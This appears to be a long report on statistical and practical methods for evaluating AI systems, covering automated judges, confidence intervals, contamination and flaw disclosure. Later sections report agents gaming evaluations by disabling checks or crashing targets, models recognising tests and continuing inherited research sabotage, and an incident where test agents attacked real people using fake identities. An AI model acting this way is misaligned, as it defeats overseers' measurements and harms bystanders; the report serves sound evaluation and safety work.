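| Method | Margin around a true rate of 5.9% |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels, no judge | ±3.3 percentage points |
| Judge's count, corrected with the 1978 formula | ±4.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.6 |

With failures this rare, the older correction does worse than ignoring the judge, because a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate applies to 941 sound answers. But it still works when the labelled sample contains a different proportion of failures from the test, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. That would suit an assessor who had deliberately collected extra failures for people to label.

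### Evidence on automated judges

Recent measurements show how much a judge's error rates can vary. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used two models to judge answers that two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to difficult exam questions. It scored each judge by adding sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge whose verdicts carry no information scores 0. The judge in the example above would score 0.85.

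| Judge and subject | Judging Gemma 3's answers | Judging Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, mathematics | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large, biology | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma 3's biology answers were barely distinguishable from noise. In mathematics, the two smaller models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the gap in Mistral Large's raw verdicts was 4.6 points in the opposite direction. Stronger judges may do better, and marking answers against a clear written rule about tax may be easier than marking biology, but an assessor would have to test both possibilities.

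The table also shows why reusing a judge's error rates for a different chatbot is risky. Suppose the example judge flags 10% of the answers from each of two chatbots, but wrongly flags 5% of the first chatbot's sound answers and 10% of the second's, perhaps because of the second one's style. The first chatbot then has a true failure rate of 5.9%, and the second has no failures. An assessor who measured the judge's error rates on the first chatbot and reused them for the second would report 5.9% for both. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, such reuse gave a confident result that favoured the wrong model.

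An LLM judge's scores still need correcting even when the judge agrees well with people. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated biased judges and counted how often their raw scores would lead researchers to report a difference that did not exist. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk peaked when agreement scores were 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers often describe as "almost perfect". For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement, measured by kappa, reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. A likely explanation is that a consistent judge has little random error to mask a small bias, so the bias looks like a real difference.

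Arawjo suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and calls anything below 0.2 too poor to use. The judge in the worked example would reach about 0.44, enough for 200 human labels to give as precise an estimate as a little over 300 would without the judge. That gain is useful, but probably smaller than most buyers of automated judges expect.

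People must label a random sample, since a convenient one may contain only easy cases. The assessor should also use separate sets of answers to improve the judge's instructions and to measure its errors. All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If agreement between the annotators has a kappa of 0.48, some of the judge's apparent mistakes will be the annotators' errors.

### From a count to an interval

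Suppose the annotators found 18 failures in 300 answers, a rate of 6%. Another 300 questions of the same kind would probably produce a different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that includes the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

The formula in most textbooks gives 6% ± 2.7 points, or 3.3% to 8.7%. It works poorly for rare failures, and if a test finds none, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the system could never fail. The Wilson interval avoids this. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of answers and z = 1.96, it is:

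(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 failures in 300 answers, this interval runs from 3.8% to 9.3%. Arawjo recommends it for small tests with yes-or-no results. For tests with fewer than 100 items, Arawjo advises against the popular alternative, resampling the data ("bootstrapping"), because it tends to produce intervals that are too narrow.

A system that passes every question in a test may still fail on others. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would answer 300 questions without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, a test of n answers with no failures cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 3/n at 95% confidence.

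These intervals account only for random sampling error. If the assessor chose unrepresentative questions or the annotators misread the rule, the true rate may lie well outside them.

### Questions grouped by topic

The Wilson interval assumes that each question provides separate evidence. Suppose instead that the 300 questions cover 30 topics, with ten on each. If the chatbot has the wrong rule for gifts between siblings, it may fail most of the ten questions on that topic, and the later failures add little information to the first.

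Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if questions on a topic are no more alike than any others and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. For m questions per topic and a correlation r, the effective number of questions is:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 questions give about as much information as 107 independent ones (300 / 2.8), and the interval widens from 3.8–9.3% to about 2.8–12.2%. Using 300 topics with one question each would avoid the problem but take more work to write. Assessors with a choice should usually add topics before adding questions to existing ones.

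### The questions asked and the questions people might ask

An interval can be calculated correctly but for the wrong measure of accuracy. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two measures in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the exact questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

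Suppose a tax chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question. If it fails 18 of 300 test questions, its failure rate on that test is exactly 6%. Its failure rate on other people's tax questions could still be anywhere from about 4% to 9%. The public needs that range because they will ask their own questions.

NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that the usual calculation gives an interval that is too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the test questions but not on the wider population of questions. Publishing only the test-question result would make one model look better than the evidence supports.

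The report recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a technique common in other fields. In simple terms, such a model gives every system an ability and every question a difficulty, and estimates them together:

log(chance of success / chance of failure) = ability − difficulty

Keller and colleagues tried this method on 22 language models and three well-known tests. It produced similar accuracy estimates with narrower intervals, but it needs more assumptions than a simple average. NIST notes that assessors can check some of those assumptions against the data.

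The estimates also help to diagnose a test. Several models averaged about 83% both on questions about reading simple tables and on questions about logical fallacies. Each table question tended to get the same result every time, with larger differences between questions. The models were less consistent when they answered the same fallacy question again. A team could fix the failures on tables by studying the hard questions, but the inconsistency on fallacies would affect users unpredictably.

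This method is useful when several systems answer the same questions or one system answers them several times. If one system answers each question only once, the method adds little because it can't distinguish a hard question from bad luck.

### Repeated runs

Many systems vary their answers at random. A setting called "temperature" controls this randomness, but setting it to zero does not remove all the variation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) attributes some of the remaining variation to the way providers process requests in batches, and recommends running each question more than once.

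How much repetition helps depends on where the variation comes from. If B is the variation between questions, W the variation between runs of the same question, n the number of questions and k the number of runs:

standard error = √((B + W/k) / n)

Suppose that the chatbot's failure rate is 6% and the variation divides equally between B and W.

| Test | Answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 questions, once each | 300 | ±2.7 percentage points |
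| 300 questions, five times each | 1,500 | ±2.1 |
| 1,500 questions, once each | 1,500 | ±1.2 |

Repeating a test requires no new questions, but additional runs soon add little precision. An assessor who treated the 1,500 answers from five runs as answers to 1,500 separate questions would report ±1.2 points and considerably overstate the precision.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) avoids this mistake. Its researchers asked the same prompts under several conditions, including with and without web search, and used mixed models to account for which answers came from the same prompt. They also corrected for the number of comparisons, because testing 20 topics at the usual 5% level produces one false alarm on average even when no real differences exist. They used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings,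 and labelled tests not covered by this correction as exploratory.

### Comparing two systems

When two systems answer the same questions, the assessor should compare them question by question, which can reveal a difference even when their separate intervals overlap. For example, if chatbot A fails 18 of 300 questions and chatbot B fails 30, their intervals of 3.8–9.3% and 7.1–13.9% overlap, but the systems may still differ.

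But both chatbots may have failed the same 14 questions. In that case, A alone failed four and B alone failed 16, so only those 20 questions distinguish them. If the chatbots were equally good, each of the 20 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur about 1% of the time. This is strong evidence that A is better, and the difference is probably between one and seven percentage points.

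If the chatbots had shared only two failures, 16 failures would have been A's alone and 28 B's alone. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so the evidence of a difference would be much weaker even though the two failure rates were the same. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test, and Arawjo recommends a slightly adjusted version for small tests. Readers can't run the test if an assessor publishes only the two totals.

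### How many questions to ask

The number of questions depends on the decision the test has to support. For a margin of error E around an expected rate p, an assessor needs roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

If the expected rate is 6%, a margin of error of two percentage points requires about 540 questions, and a margin of one point requires about 2,170. Halving the margin always requires four times as many questions.

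Checking a pass mark can take more questions than people expect. Suppose the limit on false assurances about house gifts is 2%, and a chatbot passes if its observed rate is within that limit. In a test of 300 questions, it can fail up to six and still pass. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 3% would then pass about one time in five.

The assessor could instead require the whole confidence interval to lie below 2%, which allows at most one failure in 300 questions. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would then fail the test about 80% of the time, and would need a test of around 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of passing. The assessor has to decide in advance whether the pass mark applies to the observed rate or to the top of the interval, because this determines whether the public bears the risk of a bad chatbot passing by chance or the developer bears the risk of a good one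 failing.

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size. For 80% power to detect a fall in the failure rate from 6% to 3% after a repair, an assessor needs about 750 answers from each version if the two versions answer different questions. Asking both versions the same questions could reduce this to about 430 questions, if the repair fixes failures on 4% of them and causes new failures on 1%.

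Trying out different settings also uses up questions. The network's guidance suggests using 70–80% of the questions to adjust prompts and other settings and keeping 20–30% for the final result. With 300 questions, that leaves 60 to 90 for the final result. Five failures in 90 answers give an interval of about 2% to 12%, which is too wide for most decisions. The guidance describes the percentages as only a rule of thumb, and an assessor with a small set would do better to adjust the settings on a few dozen questions and keep the rest for the final result.

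Testing with random questions becomes impractical when failures are very rare. An assessor would need about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

### Why a contest cannot supply the failure rate

In a contest, as CAISI describes it, participants compete to develop new attacks. Their questions are not a random sample of what users ask, so nobody can use their success rate to calculate how often a system would fail in ordinary use.

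A large number of attempts can make a success rate look more precise than it is. Attacks in Gray Swan's late 2025 contest succeeded 3.2% of the time, which gives an interval of 3.1% to 3.3% under the Wilson formula. That interval is too narrow because the formula treats the 271,588 attempts as independent, although participants reused methods that worked. Even a properly widened interval would describe only those participants, under that contest's prizes and closing date.

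Converting the rate into expected harm requires a number that no contest provides:

successful attacks = number of attacks × success rate per attack

If a service has a million conversations, one in 1,000 of them contains a single attack, and 3% of attacks succeed, then 30 conversations will go wrong. At the same rate, one criminal who automates 100,000 attempts will succeed 3,000 times. The criminal may be more or less skilled than the contestants, which would change the rate.

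The contest result also wouldn't cover mistakes that happen without an attack. An assessor who wants to measure those too should have annotators judge a random sample of ordinary conversations by the same rule, and publish that result separately.

### Official guidance on statistics

NIST has published two documents on these questions in 2026: the report on statistical models and a draft guide, AI 800-2, released in January. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers tests that software runs and marks, and is mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or assess AI. Its three parts cover setting objectives and choosing tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

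*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) describes draft guidance under which assessors should report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the test covered. According to the draft, automated tests work best for structured tasks with stable, checkable answers and are less suitable for tasks that are subjective, change over time, or involve people. For example, they would suit questions about settled tax rules but not judgments about whether an answer is insulting. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version yet.

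The international network based its guidance partly on this draft. The guidance tells assessors to check automated judges against human verdicts on a representative sample, to use power analysis where possible when choosing the number of questions, and to report uncertainty. It also mentions prediction-powered inference as an option. The advice is sound, but assessors without a statistician would struggle to follow it, because the document contains no worked calculations and leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

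Red-teaming and studies of human users are also out of scope. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November, begins to fill part of that gap by covering how to measure AI's effect on people's ability to carry out a task. ARIA's combined score still needs its own method, and NIST lists capturing measurement uncertainty and carrying it through to the final score as unfinished work. Until that work is done, nobody can say whether a Meal Planner score of 6.30 differs from one of 5 by more than chance.

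## Keeping tests secret and contained

A confidence interval accounts for luck in the choice of questions, but not for a system that has already seen them. LITRG published its question about giving a house to a sister, along with the correct answer. GDS could fix that answer alone, and a second test with the same question would then make GOV.UK Chat look better at tax than it is. Results can also mislead if a system behaves differently because it recognises a test, or if it scores well without doing the task. When the system is an AI agent, a poorly contained test can harm people outside the test.

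### Questions the system has already seen

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, so published test questions can end up in the training data, sometimes with their answers. An assessor can check for this by writing new questions to the same specification and comparing the scores. If a model gets 90% of 300 published questions right but only 78% of 300 new ones, the gap of 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about six, so luck is unlikely to explain it. But the new questions might be harder. To find out, the assessor can give both sets to an older model whose training ended before the first set was published. If the older model does equally well on both, the newer one was probably trained on the published questions.

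Assessors usually protect a test by holding it out, which means keeping its questions from developers and out of training data. One example is DualChem, a chemistry test that the American company Scale AI built with CAISSI and published in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts put together its 600 questions and that evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. DualChem asks realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, such as how to synthesise a protein, whereas earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests.

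Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered around 50% of the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the best models are clearly ahead of the typical one, but a two-point gap between models may be due to chance. A high score is neither good nor bad in itself, because the same knowledge can help both an honest chemist and a poisoner.

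Scale's more worrying finding is that models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. The researchers expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Scale also wanted to study how much a novice gains from a model, but a set of questions can't measure that directly. In the Oxford medical trial, people often failed to get information that the model could provide.

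Outsiders cannot check a secret test. Researchers could find the faulty questions in MMLU because anyone can read them. If 6% of DualChem's answers were wrong, readers would depend on Scale or CAISSI to notice and disclose the errors. An assessor can reduce this problem by publishing a few sample questions and having a second body check a random selection of the rest. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the full set, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a question. If it then releases the questions when it retires the test, readers can confirm that they had not changed.

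Test questions also become less secret with use, because an assessor who tests a model through its developer's API sends the developer every question. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, and the assessor can run open-weight models on its own computers. It is still sensible to hold back some questions that no system has received.

Scale's part in DualChem helped CAISSI, which is a small centre. CAISSI chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale supplied the capacity to build the test. But Scale also works for private companies, and in June 2025 Meta, which develops its own models, took a 49% stake in it. A company with ties to developers therefore had access to questions that developers are not supposed to see. There is no sign that any of the questions leaked, but the public cannot verify this.

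Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. He also said Scale could build similar tests in any field the government cares about, which gives the company a commercial reason to present the first one as a success. It would be safer for the company to write the questions and for the centre to check the answers, keep the final set and run the official tests.

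### Scoring well without doing the task

An agent with internet access can look up answers during a test, even if they were never in its training data. It can also exploit a weakness in the scoring. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how CAISI searched the records of its own past tests for both problems. The percentages are minimum estimates of the share of runs in which an agent succeeded by cheating.

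| Test | What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cyberattack tasks) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Disabled checks that its solution had to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (cyberattack tasks) | Crashed the target instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

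Most of these rates are too low to matter much, but 4.8% could change a conclusion. If agents appeared to succeed in 30% of runs, cheating would account for about one success in six.

UK AISI looked for attempts to cheat, including failed ones. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using an out-of-scope or forbidden action as a shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Every model the institute checked tried to cheat in cyberattack tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. That rate isn't comparable with CAISI's, because it counts attempts, many of which fail.

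Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. The models did not consistently admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. UK AISI therefore had another model read the full record of each run, and its staff manually review the records behind every capability result it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but it acknowledges that these methods may become less effective as models improve.

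The assessor should decide beforehand how to count runs that involve cheating. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 runs, ten of them by cheating. Counting those ten as failures gives a success rate of 30%, and excluding them gives 33%. The agent might have solved some of the ten legitimately if the loophole had not existed, so it is usually best to close it and rerun those tasks.

### Recognising a test

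Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the system can tell it is being tested. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026) describes 297 scenarios in which four Anthropic models worked as research agents inside an AI company. None of the models sabotaged the research without prompting, but all four could reliably distinguish the scenarios from records of real use when asked.

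Finding no failures in 297 scenarios would normally rule out a failure rate much above 1%, but only where the model behaves as it did in the test. Suppose an agent misuses its access in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of the test scenarios. The assessor will measure a failure rate of 1%, a fifth of the true figure. If the agent recognises every scenario, the assessor will find no failures, however often it misuses its access in real tasks.

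UK AISI's finding does not prove that this happened. A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may behave the same way regardless. But if the model's written reasoning doesn't mention testing, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't notice the test. Failure First's analysis of Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model lists a rate of about 29% for unstated awareness of being evaluated.

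In a second test from the same study, UK AISI gave the models a record in which an earlier agent had begun to sabotage the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. A model may rarely inherit such a record in real work, so the 7% does not predict how often Mythos Preview would sabotage research in practice. But the test shows that a model with a clean result in one test can fail in slightly different circumstances.

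Assessors can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks and removing artificial names and other clues. This is hard to do well. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of the operators was, despite staff precautions. Assessors should also compare how a model behaves in scenarios it identifies as tests with how it behaves in those it takes for real. Where the operator allows it, they can apply the same judging rule to a sample of real use, because even a realistic test cannot fully replace real use.

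### UK AISI's incident in July 2026

Realistic tests carry their own risks when an agent can reach the internet. In July 2026 UK AISI compared two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to find out what a capable attacker could do with the models. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff found that an agent had been targeting real people, and they stopped all the runs within about an hour.

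AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Its totals give this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. A human reviewer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but it conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

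The public could not get Mythos 5 in this form, so the 21% does not measure how the model behaves in ordinary use. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution. Agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions, so the error can't be the whole explanation.

The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. A few early actions may therefore have raised the total, and the agents' success at the task became harder to interpret. Proper containment would have made the measurements more reliable, in addition to protecting the public.

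Two follow-up studies appeared on 23 October. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the task from one point in the original record. Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% applies only to replays from that point, when much of the groundwork for an attack may already have been in place. The difference between the models is still strong evidence that the choice of model mattered, since all four started from similar conditions.

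When UK AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people despite* (2026). The model sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. A model that believes it is being tested might therefore behave worse, not just better. UK AISI cautions that written reasoning alone cannot establish what caused the behaviour.

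The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it should do so in future. But the replays suggest that an instruction is not enough and that an assessor also needs technical barriers that work even if an agent ignores the instruction.

After the incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyberattack tests. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its testing. With help from the NCSC, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The institute had also promised extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. These changes address the main causes it identified, although the set-up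 mistake in its later test, Zero Energy, suggests that some errors will still get through.

### What assessors owe to outsiders

The owners of systems in a red-teaming contest agree to the attacks, and participants in a user trial agree to take part, but the volunteer whom UK AISI's agent tried to deceive had not agreed to be involved. An assessor should therefore keep agents away from outside people who have not given permission and outside systems whose owners have not.

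UK AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose, but other assessors have done so by accident. Anthropic describes four incidents, all in tests built by one outside partner, in which Claude was told it had no internet access when it did. Assessors should test the barriers before each exercise instead of relying on a description of them.

Assessors also need to tell the people affected, who may not know that anything happened. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic found three of these incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 past runs, and that two of the organisations it reached had not noticed the intrusion. The article argues that testing contracts should also let an evaluator warn earlier clients when it discovers a fault in a shared set-up. To do that, the evaluator must record the configuration used for every run. In its August report,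 AISI said it was auditing its past tests for similar behaviour that might have gone unnoticed.

Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte del* (2026) describes a proposal for testing AI agents in stages. Assessors would start with simulated networks and invented targets, then move to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. They would allow contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations and human approval. A closed test may underestimate what a real attacker could achieve, but this limitation is acceptable because assessors can state it in the results, whereas they may be unable to undo harm to a bystander.

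Some developers now impose such precautions on their assessors. Dey reports in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* that outside organisations testing Anthropic's models with reduced safeguards must isolate them, deny internet access by default, check the environment's security beforehand and monitor the tests throughout. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* adds that they must also check whether the tasks are possible. These conditions are reasonable, but they give the company being assessed more say over how others test its models. Assessors should accept rules about containment but not let the company use them to choose the questions or delay unwelcome findings.

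On 16 October, CAISSI and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test powerful agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices include limiting agents to approved network destinations, placing decoys that reveal when an agent has strayed, and planning how to shut agents down if the monitoring fails. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before tests start or resume. The agencies also ask organisations to share details of incidents and near-misses with the government, and with the public where appropriate. The people an agent targeted should hear first, since they may have accounts to secure or code to check. Before publishing its report, UK AISI contacted GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with the platform to remove what the agents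 had left behind and notify the users they had approached.

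## Reporting flaws and checking the repairs

An assessment should produce a flaw report for whoever can repair the system and a public account of how far everyone else can rely on it. If the house-gift test finds 18 false assurances, GDS needs the 18 conversations, and homeowners need to know that the chatbot sometimes gets this question wrong.

### What the two documents contain

| Item | Flaw report | Public account |
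|---|---|---|
| Version and date | The exact version, the time, the country, and whether the assessor used the website, app or API | The version and dates, and any change to the system since |
| Access level | Which filters and account restrictions were off | How the assessor's access differed from an ordinary user's |
| Scenario | The whole conversation, including the steps before the failure | The user, the task and the conditions |
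| Instructions | The full text | The full text, or a description if the text would help attackers |
| Judging rule | The rule, and the part of it that the output broke | The rule, and how often annotators agreed |
| Numbers | Failures and attempts, including attempts that did not reproduce the failure | Rates with their uncertainty, and the undecidable cases |
| Funding | Who paid, and any reward the reporter is seeking | Who paid, who chose the tests and who could edit the text |
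| Not tested | Other versions and products that may share the flaw | The uses, users, languages and attacks that the test left out |

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *FLARE-AI* that developers say they need to know the model, version, access route and location to fix a flaw quickly. Most of the reporting forms in the paper's survey ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has disclosed the flaw publicly or is about to, because that affects what they repair first, but only two of the 12 reporting systems surveyed ask for this.

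Feffer and colleagues found published reports that mention red-teaming without describing the instructions at all. Reports can use the 13 headings from their review to describe instructions that are too risky to print in full.

An invented finding about an imaginary chatbot, TaxGuide, shows how much these details change a claim. The overclaim might be:

> Independent tests prove that TaxGuide is unsafe. It gives false tax advice 6% of the time.

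A sound version is longer:

> From 2 to 6 March we asked TaxGuide 3.2, through its public website, 300 questions about giving a house to a relative, each from a different homeowner. Two annotators, using the attached instructions and judging rule, found that 18 answers (6%; 95% confidence interval 3.8% to 9.3%) wrongly implied that no tax could be due. They could not classify another nine. We did not test other taxes, deliberate attacks or what people did with the answers. A charity paid for the work, and TaxGuide's maker had no control over it.

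The second version drops "unsafe" because whether a 6% error rate is acceptable depends on what else the homeowner would have relied on. It also replaces "independent" with facts that let readers judge the independence. If the chatbot had made no mistakes, "TaxGuide passed independent testing" would be just as poor a summary.

### Private notice, delay, repair and publication

Software security has an established procedure for flaw reports, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

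1. The finder tells the maker privately, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. The two agree on a delay before anyone publishes.
3. The maker repairs the flaw, and ideally the finder checks the repair.
4. They publish, so that users know to update and other makers can look for the same flaw.

Longpre and colleagues write that the security community has developed coordinated disclosure over three decades. Under this practice, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker and publishes it after a delay. The delay protects users while the flaw is unrepaired, and the publication date gives the maker a reason to fix it quickly. American civilian agencies must now have disclosure policies, and the paper cites research in which disclosure led companies to repair flaws much faster.

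Every step of this procedure is harder with AI systems. Their outputs vary, so the maker may be unable to reproduce a real flaw. If a prompt causes a failure one time in 20, a maker who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of seeing nothing wrong and may close the report. The finder has the same difficulty when checking the repair, since ten answers without a failure are weak evidence that it worked. Many AI services also change without showing users a version number, which makes it hard to tell whether the flaw was repaired or just didn't appear in that test.

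Several companies' models may share a flaw. In Gray Swan's late-2025 contest, for example, one contestant's method worked on nine models. The finder then has to notify each company, and the first company to fix the flaw exposes the others if it publishes the details. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that developers should disclose significant risks and remedies to one another, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

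The hardest problem is deciding whether a behaviour is a flaw. A program that lets a stranger read someone's email is clearly broken, but a chatbot that explains how a common poison works may be helping a student, and its maker may have intended it to. The person reporting the behaviour and the system's maker need a statement of what the system is supposed to do before they can agree that it has failed.

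### The DEF CON contest of 2024

The organisers of a contest at the DEF CON conference in August 2024 tried to solve this problem by writing that statement first. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), several of whom ran and judged the event, describe it in *To Err is AI*. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful content. A document called a model card claimed that OLMo supported all common uses and that WildGuard prevented harmful ones. The organisers deliberately made these claims impossibly ambitious to give participants plenty to disprove.

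Participants had to submit a documented argument, and a panel judged whether the problem was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. Over two days, 495 people produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

Most early reports contained a single prompt that had produced a harmful answer. The panel sent them back because one failure might only reflect the system's known error rate. This left many participants unrewarded, so the panel began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for evidence of a systematic one. People then found that they could mass-produce attacks for $50 each, and by the end of the first day the panel had stopped paying the $50 prize for jailbreaks. One security engineer, annoyed by both decisions, kept going and learned to demonstrate general failures. He earned $2,350, almost a third of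 all the money paid.

His progress is decent evidence that people who are good at attacking systems can learn to write proper flaw reports, although he needed repeated conversations with the judges. An online programme with thousands of participants couldn't offer that much help. McGregor and colleagues suggest publishing examples of successful reports and giving reporters a tool for labelling each output as safe or unsafe. They call the tool the most powerful addition that could be made to a future event.

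The software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not submit the failures and hide the successes. Spot checks still found arguments that did not match the data. The reports also exposed a mistake the organisers had made in the application, rather than a flaw in either model. They had set up WildGuard to ask OLMo to refuse harmful requests, when WildGuard should have blocked them outright.

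Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. In response, the panel changed the model card to exclude legal advice. McGregor and colleagues believe this substantially reduces the risk of harm from responsible users. That seems optimistic, because although the new wording may help a company deciding whether to build a legal service on OLMo, someone who just asks it a legal question has probably never seen the model card. If narrowing the stated purpose counts as a repair, a maker can also claim to have fixed almost any flaw without changing the system. A public account of repairs should therefore list changes to the documentation separately from changes to what the system does.

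### The 2025 proposal and a shared reporting form

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed a broader remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted testers to file standard flaw reports and follow rules of conduct, companies to run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith testers from legal action, and a shared system to send each report to everyone the flaw affects.

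FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, puts much of the first and third ideas into practice. The team examined 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security bodies and universities. The systems' forms had between seven and 53 fields. Reporters wanted short forms, but recipients wanted more detail. Three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight shared reports with other organisations or coordinated with them.

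The new form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Sending such material can be a crime, so answering "yes" to the third question replaces the rest of the form with guidance on contacting the right authorities. Otherwise, only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. The reporter can then send one report to several developers, security agencies and public databases, or download it without sending it.

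This would save work for someone who has found a flaw in five companies' models, but it doesn't oblige any of the companies to repair it. Security researchers tried early versions of the form with flaws they had already found, and their comments improved it. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the system increases reporting or speeds up repairs. The experts came mainly from North America and Europe.

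### Repairs after government tests

The best-documented repairs after government testing date from 2025. OpenAI says it fixed the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them. It does not say whether CAISI repeated the attack on the repaired version.

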